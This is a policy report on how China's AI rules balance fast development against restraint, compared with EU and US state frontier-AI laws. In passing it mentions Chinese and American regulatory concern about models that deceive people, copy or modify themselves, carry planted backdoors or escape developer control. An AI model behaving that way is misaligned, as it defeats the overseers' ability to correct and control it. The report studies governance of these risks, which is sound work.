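# Speed and restraint in the AI policy of China and other non-Western states

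## What speed and restraint mean, and who decides AI policy in China

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each government wants its own companies to lead. Officials in both countries also worry that AI could spread forbidden or false content, eliminate jobs, help hackers and weapon makers, or escape human control. Limits that reduce these harms often slow development or reduce companies' sales. Western lawmakers now also have practical reasons to ask how China's government and others outside the West weigh fast development against such limits.

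Opponents of AI regulation in the United States often argue that China will not hold back. In May 2026 President Donald Trump called off an executive order on testing new AI models a few hours before the signing. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, reports that Trump told reporters the country was leading China and nothing should get in the way of that lead. A slimmer order followed in June. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, quotes similar arguments from Senator Ted Cruz and from lobbyists who wanted a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Sheehan objects that China already had the world's heaviest AI rules during the years in which its companies largely caught up. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to help "pace" the industry.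 Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, saw no sign so far that Beijing wanted to slow down as well.

Speed, in this debate, means giving priority to building and spreading AI quickly. A state can do this through funding, targets, light rules or fast approvals. One example is AI+, China's national programme of August 2025 for spreading AI through the economy. Restraint means a limit that a state accepts or imposes on AI even though some development, use or sales will be lost. A ban on something no company wanted to build is therefore not restraint. A government can pursue speed and restraint at the same time, for example by investing heavily in AI while keeping a chatbot off the market for months.

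"Non-Western" is a loose label for governments outside North America, democratic Europe, Australia and New Zealand. It covers American allies such as Japan and South Korea as well as Russia, India, Brazil, the Gulf monarchies and much of Asia and Africa. These states do not form a bloc. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). South Korea and India have hosted meetings in the summit series that Hajdari calls Western-led, and China signed the declaration from the first summit. Taking part in either the organization or the summits doesn't reliably show how strictly a government treats AI at home.

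### Three kinds of restraint

Content control means rules on what AI systems may produce, above all about politics. The main Chinese example is the 2023 regulation on generative AI, which produces text, images and other media. Sheehan writes that the regulation's primary goal was to keep public models from producing content that violates the state's information controls. Developers must test their models on politically sensitive questions before release.

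Social protection means rules against harm to users and workers, such as fraud, addiction, privacy breaches and job loss. For example, China's rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that picks which posts or products a person sees, forbid excessive price discrimination. But the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) points out that information control was a central goal of the same rules. Different articles of a single regulation can therefore count as evidence for different kinds of restraint.

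Frontier risk is large-scale harm from the most capable models. It includes help with weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The clearest early Chinese text on this risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. It discusses nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and proposes "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer (2025) stress in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the framework is not binding, but they count it as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers of open-weight models.

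An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Hajdari compares such a model to a published recipe, and a closed model such as ChatGPT to a restaurant dish that customers can get only from the company. Chinese developers have favoured open release, and President Xi Jinping has urged other countries to embrace open-source AI. Open release matters for restraint because China's reviews take place before release and do not cover changes others make afterwards.

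This report keeps the three kinds apart because a state can be strict about one and relaxed about another. Knowing that Beijing makes chatbots avoid the subject of Taiwan's independence is little help in predicting whether it would hold back a model that could help someone design a pathogen.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese officials use one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. It covers a chatbot that harms a child, a hacked server and a threat to Communist Party rule. When Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024, the English version used the phrase "AI safety and security".

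Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, examined what regulators include under *anquan*. A set of standards from March 2025 lists 31 "main safety and security risks", starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as "undermining national unity and social stability". In sample test questions written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, talk of democratization in Taiwan counts as such a violation. Ten of the 17 companies behind the December pledge contributed to the standards, so Colville doubts that the companies meant the same thing by *anquan* as Western AI researchers mean by safety.

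Colville was answering Sheehan, among others, who had argued that the term was beginning to include the risks that worry researchers abroad. Their positions are closer than they look, because Sheehan and Singer agree that political content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules and expect that to continue. They add that newer, non-binding documents give far more room to weapons and loss of control. The term has therefore widened mostly in texts with less force. When an official calls for AI *anquan*, one has to look at the list of risks that follows to see which kind of restraint is meant.

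Even if the Party cared only about its own rule, it would have reason to fear loss of control, since a system that escapes human control also escapes the Party's. Speed can also be presented as a form of security. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan, for example, titled an analysis of the 2023 regulation "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a phrase common in Party circles.

### Who decides

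Formally, ministries and agencies write nearly all of China's AI regulations, but political power lies with the Party, which directs them through its own commissions and through Party committees inside each state body. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan's 2026 guide to the bureaucracy, describes this arrangement but warns that outsiders understand the bureaucracy's turf wars poorly and that parts of the guide are informed speculation. The Party leadership around Xi sets the direction and can overrule anyone below it. The State Council, China's cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, issues the large development plans, including the national AI plan of 2017 and AI+.

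The agencies' mandates are easier to establish than what their officials gain by carrying them out. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) reports that the order in which agencies sign a major regulation and the choice of coordinating agency affect budgets and careers. Agencies therefore gain by being in charge of rules and programmes. Their other incentives have to be inferred from their mandates.

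The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data and AI services. It is also the office of a Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. For most of the past five years it has concentrated on what it calls "content security", and its officials presumably worry much more about a chatbot that insults the leadership than about a product that reaches the market late. In the last two years the CAC has moved into psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents, which also expands its remit.

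The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, leans the opposite way. It is responsible for growth and investment, and it leads the work on AI+. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and showed how far China had fallen behind, the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across ministries, though it never announced this. Since mid-2023 the NDRC has been listed second among the agencies that sign key AI regulations.

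Three ministries have narrower parts:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes industrial uses of AI, co-signs the CAC's regulations and supplies much of the technical work behind them. It has reason to care whether factories and companies adopt the technology.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds major national projects and advises the leadership on where the science is going. Since 2023 it has served as the office of the Party's science and technology commission, and one of its tasks is to break China's dependence on foreign "chokepoint" technologies.
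- The Ministry of Commerce handles export controls, so it enters AI policy mainly through trade disputes.

TC260, the committee below the CAC that writes technical AI security standards, released Framework 2.0 with China's computer emergency response centre. Alibaba, Huawei, universities and research laboratories contributed to the framework. Their involvement adds expertise, but it also gives companies a say in rules they will later have to follow.

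Of these bodies, only the CAC and its standards committee have a strong institutional interest in limits on AI, and that interest began with political content. No ministry has frontier risk as its main job.

### Which documents bind, and whom

Reports on Chinese AI policy often give a law, a plan and a professor's proposal equal billing. Their force differs enormously.

Statutes, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes, rank highest after the constitution. State Council regulations come next, followed by the rules of ministries and agencies. Under the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (English text, China Daily, 2023), a ministry's rules may not add to the obligations of citizens or companies without a basis in a statute or a State Council measure. China had no national AI statute as of November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*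 (2026), although an NDRC official promised that month to speed up work on one. Ministries and agencies have therefore issued most of China's binding AI rules. These rules bind companies fully, but agencies can issue and revise them faster than the legislature can pass a law.

Companies must follow mandatory national standards, while the state only "encourages" the use of recommended ones, according to the Standardization Law as translated by the company AppInChina. China Briefing, a business advisory publication, describes recommended standards becoming de facto obligations in practice. The CAC's filing process has this effect because a public chatbot needs the regulator's acceptance, and the regulator judges by the standards.

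China's plans bind officials. In March 2026 the legislature passed a law on national development planning together with the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. China Policy's *Two Sessions* summarizes the view of Zhou Guangquan, a senior legislator, that the law strictly subordinates local and sector plans to the national one. The law covers five-year plans, so AI+ relies on the State Council's authority instead. A company can't be fined for breaking either kind of plan, as it can for breaking a regulation. But plans have more effect than their legal status suggests. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists the 2017 AI plan as non-mandatory guidance, which is legally correct, yet by the Carnegie Endowment's account the plan set ministries, provinces and companies competing to build up AI.

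Guidance such as Framework 2.0 is not binding, but it can show what is coming. Within four months of publishing the framework's first version, TC260 listed the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, are now in effect. An essay in a Party journal has no legal force either, but it shows what the editors will print and sometimes what leaders want officials to discuss. Drafts by scholars carry the least authority. One group at the China University of Political Science and Law has written a complete draft AI law with stronger governance of advanced systems. The draft is evidence of what some Chinese experts want, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that it has no legal effect.

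### What would show a priority

A government shows whether it puts speed or restraint first when it has to choose between them. Most official language avoids that choice. In July 2026 an NDRC spokesman said that AI should run both fast and steadily, like a fine horse, TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* reported. The remark doesn't show what the NDRC would do if steady development required slowing down.

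Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. Suppose that a state that puts restraint first has a 95 per cent chance of issuing a statement about responsible AI, and a state that puts speed first has a 90 per cent chance. An observer who starts at even odds and hears such a statement should conclude that the chance the state puts restraint first is about 51 per cent. If the chances of delaying a leading model for safety reasons are 40 and 5 per cent, an observer who starts at even odds and sees such a delay should put that chance at about 89 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why decisions that require a state to give something up deserve more weight than speeches.

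A rule can constrain companies as little as a statement does. China's recommendation-algorithm rules tell companies to "actively transmit positive energy", a demand too vague for anyone to enforce. The generative AI regulation did constrain companies, as a form of content control. Some waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Yet regulators had also put speed ahead of restraint when they softened the regulation's first draft, after scholars and companies objected to its effectively impossible standard of truth and accuracy in training data. Because both decisions belong to the same regulation, any judgment about "China's priority" has to be about a specific limit.

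Between 2020 and 2022, the Party cracked down on China's technology companies and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. The crackdown shows that leaders would hurt rich companies to gain control over them. It is weaker evidence that they would knowingly give up progress in AI, because many in the Party then believed that China had largely caught up with the United States in AI and that strict rules would not slow it much. The crackdown was also not about frontier risk.

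A government that lacks a rule has not necessarily chosen speed. Its leaders may think a danger is remote, or may not have understood it. And if its companies have not yet built a model with some dangerous ability, the government has not had to choose whether to hold one back.

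## What China's AI rules require

A Chinese company that wants to put a chatbot online must comply with several sets of rules that the CAC and a changing group of other agencies have issued since the end of 2021. The texts show what the state requires of the company, but not whether officials enforce all of it, and on some points the wording gives officials a lot of discretion.

### Algorithm filing

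The oldest of China's AI rules is the regulation on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022. The definition in *Translation* (2022), by Stanford University's DigiChina project, covers video app feeds as well as software that filters search results, assigns jobs to workers or generates content.

Algorithm filing, often called algorithm registration, is the duty to report details of an algorithm to the internet regulator. It applies only to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The regulation defines neither phrase, but both suggest services through which large numbers of people could form opinions or organize. The duty therefore depends on political reach, so a company with a very capable algorithm but no public audience does not have to file.

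The provider must report its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to make public within ten working days of starting the service. If the papers are complete, the CAC or its provincial office must accept the filing within 30 working days, issue a number and publish the entry. The provider then shows the number on its website or app, with a link to the entry. A separate article requires the provider to tell users the basic principles, purpose and main workings of the algorithm. The regulation does not require the provider to publish the self-assessment.

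As written, the filing requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, because the service is already running when the company files, and officials check whether the papers are complete.

Other articles of the regulation limit what the algorithm may do. Some control content, requiring providers to give prominence to "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and in lists of trending searches, and banning them from generating fake news. Others protect users and workers. Users must be able to switch recommendations off and delete the tags a platform has attached to them. Companies may not build algorithms that lead people into addiction or overspending, and platforms that assign work must protect workers' pay and rest. These limits can cost a platform money, since advertisers pay for attention and personal targeting. No article of the regulation deals with frontier risk.

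In November 2022 the CAC and two ministries added rules on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and other synthetic media), according to the law firm White & Case. The rules took effect in January 2023. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, notes that they apply to users as well as providers and cover data security, personal data, transparency, content management and labelling. Later regulations have built most on the labelling duty.

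### Who and what the Interim Measures cover

The main regulation on chatbots and image generators is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. Article 2 matters most for the question of restraint because it limits the Measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public.

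A company can train a model of any size, use it to write its own software, or sell access only to customers abroad without having any obligations under this regulation. Laws on data and personal information still apply. Selling access through an API, so that other companies can build the model into their apps, counts as providing a service. The CAC can have a foreign service blocked if it reaches mainland users without meeting the rules.

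The Measures do not mention the release of open-weight models. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Concordia AI, summarizes an article in the journal *Science* whose authors include the lead drafters of two proposed Chinese AI laws and experts from Alibaba and DeepSeek. They write that Chinese regulation exempts both scientific research and the open-sourcing of models, and they credit this with creating a friendly environment for innovation. They also warn that misuse of open models could pose "extreme risks" and recommend more caution with the most advanced ones.

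Articles 7 and 8 cover model training. A provider must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and obtain consent to use personal information. It must take "effective measures" to improve the truth and accuracy of its data, a weaker requirement than in the April 2023 draft. It must also write clear rules for labeling data, train the workers who label it by hand and check samples of their work. But these articles apply to "providers", so they bind a developer only if it offers, or plans to offer, a public service.

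The content duties are heavier. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbids, among other things, content that incites subversion, promotes separatism or harms the nation's image. Article 9 treats the provider as the producer of online content, so it is responsible for its chatbot's output much as a publisher is for an article. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, remove it, correct the model by retraining or other means, and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law with the service, and keep records.

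Most of the remaining duties are meant to protect people. Providers must take steps to prevent discrimination when they design algorithms and choose data, keep children from becoming dependent on the service, avoid collecting unnecessary personal information, and handle complaints. They must also explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work if inspectors ask.

The same regulation also contains commitments to speed, in three articles that impose no limits. Article 3 provides for "tolerant and cautious" oversight, and Articles 5 and 6 encourage home-grown chips and algorithms, shared computing resources and public platforms for training data.

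### Filing a generative AI service

Article 17 requires providers of generative services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and complete algorithm filing. White & Case reads the article as requiring both before launch. On that reading, a chatbot company can't release its product until it has done both, while the operator of a video feed can file after launch.

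The Measures do not include a method for assessing a model. TC260 supplied one in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). That document became the basis for a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organizations that drafted the standard. It is a recommended standard, but companies follow it when preparing their filings.

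Under TC260's 2024 document, a company that builds on someone else's model must use one already on file with the regulator. In effect, this excludes foreign models that nobody has filed in China.

The company must then screen its training data. Before collecting from a website or dataset, it checks a random sample, and if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it must not collect from that source. It checks again after collection and then filters all the data. The 2024 document also barred companies from training on information that the authorities have blocked under cybersecurity law. These rules extend content control deep into the development process, because they determine what a model can learn.

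The company then builds its own tests, which cover 31 types of risk. Eight concern "socialist core values", nine discrimination, five commercial violations, seven the rights of other people, and two the accuracy and usefulness of answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions, with 50 or more for each type of political or discrimination risk and 20 or more for each of the others. A separate set of at least 500 questions covers things the model should refuse to answer. Another 500 cover things it should not refuse, including questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The company has to update all these questions every month, and a list of at least 10,000 keywords every week.

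The minimum samples and pass marks are as follows:

| What the company tests | Minimum random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% free of listed risks |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% free of listed risks |
| Answers to risk questions, judged by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers to risk questions, judged by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
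| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The requirement in the last row prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse all political questions. The company has to get the model to discuss Chinese history acceptably, which is harder than making it refuse.

The 90 per cent mark is an average over all 31 risks, so a model could meet the written minimum while failing one category completely. If a model gave unacceptable answers to all 50 questions on separatism in a bank of 2,000, a random draw of 1,000 would include about 25 of them, and the model could still pass comfortably. Officials may be much stricter about separatism than the written minimum requires.

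The company may run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. Under the 2024 document, it records whether the service conforms to each provision, does not conform or falls outside it, and gives evidence. If the service fails a provision, the company can still show that another measure achieves the same effect or explain how it plans to comply, though the overall verdict then drops to "partially met". The company's legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the legal part sign an in-house report.

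The report goes to the regulator as part of the filing. TC260's document sets no deadline for the regulator's decision, and an open-ended wait can cost a company more than the tests. After launch, the provider must keep staff to monitor output, suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material and reassess the model after major updates.

An app that only calls a model already on file faces simpler requirements. Its operator must register with the provincial office of the CAC and show users which filed model the app uses. Much of the burden of generative AI filing therefore falls on the companies that build models, while the thousands of shops, schools and software firms that use those models can deploy AI faster. This fits the government's aims of spreading AI through the economy and controlling its output.

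The standard is demanding, but its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts. They cite fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies replace their models. China issued a companion standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, in April 2025, but the translators had found no public copy of the final version when they published their English translation of the draft.

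### Frontier risk in the filing standard

TC260's 2024 document contained one passage on frontier risk. It told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The passage set no test, sample size or pass mark.

The 2025 standard repeats most of the older requirements in more detail, but no such passage appears in its list of risks or its sections on data, models and safety measures. An answer that helps someone make a weapon might still count as "endangering national security" or promoting terrorism, though a company could build a question bank that meets the listed minimum without including any questions about pathogens or malware. The standard does require companies to check regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted in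 a model, and to separate training systems from those that serve customers. These measures help protect against intruders and data leaks, but they do not measure how dangerous the model itself could be.

The one procedure that can delay a Chinese chatbot tests mainly for political content and harm to users, so a delay is evidence of restraint only in those areas.

### Labels, companions and agents

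Since September 2025, another regulation has required providers to put a visible or audible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms that spread the content must check for the hidden label and warn users. The labels protect the public by helping people recognize faked video calls and forged photographs, and they also help the authorities control content by tracing rumours to their source.

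The rules on AI companions are the clearest recent case of social protection. The CAC and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* compares them with the December 2025 draft. The final text forbids virtual partners and virtual family members for minors and requires parental consent for users under 14. Companies must offer different modes for different age groups.

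The agencies loosened the draft rules for adults. The rules now cover only services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", which leaves out tutoring bots and office assistants. The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal. The final version requires "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. Keeping people on call for every crisis would have been expensive for a service with millions of users. The agencies kept the ban on virtual partners for minors, even though companies lose a whole group of customers.

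Rules for AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks on their own, are at an earlier stage. In spring 2026, TC260 published a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats, most of them near-term, such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools. It also discusses limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which are relevant to loss of control. The report proposes eight standards and prioritizes six for the next one to two years. Guidelines on agents followed in May 2026. Neither document requires an agent to have a licence or pass a test before release.

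The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has higher legal rank but less immediate effect. Its new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, supply data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring. AI Safety in China points out that the article is in a chapter on support and promotion and gives developers no new binding duties. It may still matter to regulators, since ministries need a basis in higher law when they add to companies' obligations, and the mention of risk monitoring gives them a weak basis that they did not have before.

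TC260 also issued a guide to AI emergencies in September 2025 that sets out four levels of severity and procedures for reporting serious incidents to regulators. It covers leaked data, attacks on models and harmful content such as hacking instructions, but it does not discuss loss of control.

### Training and internal use

Most of these rules apply to services offered to the public. The main exception is a set of measures on ethics review, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions issued on 2 April 2026. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up AI ethics committees to review projects before they go ahead, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. An earlier draft asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text drops that phrase. Institutions may use an outside service centre for reviews,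 but the same centre may not carry out both reviews of one project.

On paper, these measures cover models that are never released, which the Interim Measures do not. How much they restrain developers depends on standards for assessing risks and training reviewers, which state-linked institutes are still preparing. A company's internal committee is also in a weaker position than an outside regulator. The measures could become China's most important rule on frontier risk if the standards told committees to stop projects with dangerous capabilities, but they could equally become routine paperwork.

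| Rule | Main kind of restraint | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing, 2022 | Content control, with social protection in other articles of the regulation | Public services that can influence opinion |
| Training-data duties in the Interim Measures, 2023 | Social protection and content control | Training, but only for public services |
| Generative AI filing, 2023 | Mostly content control | Training data and output of public services, before launch |
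| Labelling, 2023 and 2025 | Social protection and content control | Generated content and the platforms that spread it |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, 2026 | None directly | Duties of the state |
| Ethics review, 2026 | Depends on standards still in preparation | Research and development projects, before they start |
| AI companion rules, 2026 | Social protection | Services offering continuous emotional interaction |

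AI companies increasingly use their best models internally before they sell them, for instance to write code and run experiments. Any serious harm a model caused at that stage would happen before the model was reviewed in the filing process.

### A general AI law

A national AI statute could close this gap or write it into law. Within months of ChatGPT's release, China's State Council said it would work towards one, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). More than three years later, there are several complete drafts, all written by scholars.

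The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences produced the first draft, and the China University of Political Science and Law the second. Nanjing University's version, published in April 2026, is only 13 pages long and leaves the detail to later regulations. According to AI Safety in China, it would ban some uses, including large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors, and put extra duties on high-risk uses in areas such as health care, courts and critical infrastructure. Most of its categories are based on how people use AI, and only one on what a system can do. The abilities named in that category include "social mobilization", a long-standing concern in algorithm filing.

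A fourth group, at Zhejiang University, published its proposal in the autumn. Red Star News (2026) reported that the scholars cut it from 174 articles to 99 over about half a year. In Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), scholars say the draft protects users' rights and addresses companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms. Such a law could loosen some restrictions and give the rest a firmer legal basis.

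Chinese experts do not agree that a general law should come soon. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that conditions were "not ripe" and that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. In May, the State Council's legislative plan nonetheless called for faster work on a comprehensive law for the "healthy development" of AI. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) shows that the legislature's plan was more cautious, asking the bodies concerned to press on with research and drafting but leaving the timing of any deliberation open.

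Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that China's path is to regulate field by field first and pass a unified law once conditions are ready. Zhi wants that law to emphasize innovation and give companies room for trial and error. Zhi would also move algorithm filing and security assessment from agency rules into higher-ranking law at a suitable time, to give them more authority. A new statute could therefore keep the present system, with its focus on public services, and make it harder to challenge.

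The NDRC has since backed legislation. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its innovation and high-technology department, said that China would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. Wang also promised faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, along with safety standards and ethical norms for AI's whole life cycle, Caixin reports. At the same briefing Wang spoke of monitoring job losses and preventing addiction to and emotional dependence on AI, according to the business news outlet Yicai.

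If "whole life cycle" comes to include training and testing before release, binding standards could apply to the models that the Interim Measures do not cover. But the 2025 filing standard, which already covers training data, applies only to companies that serve the public. Similar standards could cover every stage of a chatbot's life cycle without covering a laboratory's internal model.

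## How Chinese rules compare with European and American ones

In the European Union and three American states, a company's legal duties for an AI model depend mainly on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A company can therefore have duties for a model that no customer has used. Compute is a crude measure of what a model can do, but a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. China's filing rules depend instead on whether a service could influence the public.

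### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for particular uses of AI. The model rules cover "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. Under the guidelines summarized in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can produce language, images or video. A model with about a billion parameters can exceed that threshold, and leading chatbots are far larger.

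Since 2 August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers who release a model freely under an open-source licence can skip the documentation but not the copyright policy or the summary.

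Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of compute. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

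Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risks must evaluate it, partly by having testers try to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce those risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply to open-source models too. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* notes that the Commission's guidelines include loss of control among the systemic risks.

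Providers have to reduce the risks, so they can't satisfy the Act by describing a danger and launching anyway. But the Act doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or require an official to approve the model before launch. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice or persuading the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

The European Commission spent the first year offering companies help. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

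### The delay of the high-risk rules

The EU AI Act's rules on "high-risk" uses are mainly a form of social protection. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, while Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the Annex III rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the Annex I rules from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

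The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The delay lets companies use AI to sort job applicants for 16 months without safeguards that the EU had already scheduled, although the EU promises in the regulation's preamble that protection will not be reduced. Companies also have a reason to launch early, because a system that reaches the market before the new date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities.

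The same regulation tightened other limits. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and their makers have not taken reasonable precautions. The regulation also gave the Commission's AI Office power to inspect premises and impose daily penalties when it directly supervises an AI system, such as a chatbot from the company that built the underlying model.

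Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that the delay doesn't affect the duties for general-purpose models. The delay is therefore evidence that the EU gave speed more weight when deciding on social protections, but it is little evidence of how the EU approaches frontier risk. China's agencies made a similar trade-off when they loosened the draft rules on AI companions for adults.

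### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act deal almost entirely with frontier risk. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and place most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be subject to the EU's heavier duties but not to these state laws.

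The laws define catastrophic risk in the same way, as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. China's filing standard has no equivalent definition.

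California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it decides whether to release a model or use it widely inside the company (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). When the developer deploys a new model, it must publish a report that includes summaries of its risk assessments. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the EU, by contrast, has companies send similar information to regulators.

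California enforces each company's own framework rather than setting a maximum level of risk. A developer therefore runs little risk of a penalty if its framework is vague, and more if it commits to precise limits that it might exceed. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Penalties are up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company in the large-developer category.

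New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but requires incident reports within 72 hours. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, but not the safety of its model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

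New York also softened its law before it took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York kept the law but reduced the burden on developers, as China did when it revised its draft rules on generative AI.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers when its governor signed the act on 6 July 2026. Companies must file disclosure statements from January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start in January 2028. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must have access to the unredacted documents. The developer then publishes the audit report with redactions.

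The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, so an honest audit could confirm that a company kept a weak promise. The Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that companies already complying with the other two laws will need no significant new spending for more than a year. Because leading developers support the law and can comply cheaply, it is weak evidence of restraint.

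### No binding federal law

No US federal statute requires a company to test a frontier model or show it to the government before release. In June 2026, after calling off a broader executive order, Trump signed one that provides for federal vetting up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary (PBS, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, 2026). According to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), the order imposes no licensing, pre-clearance or permits.

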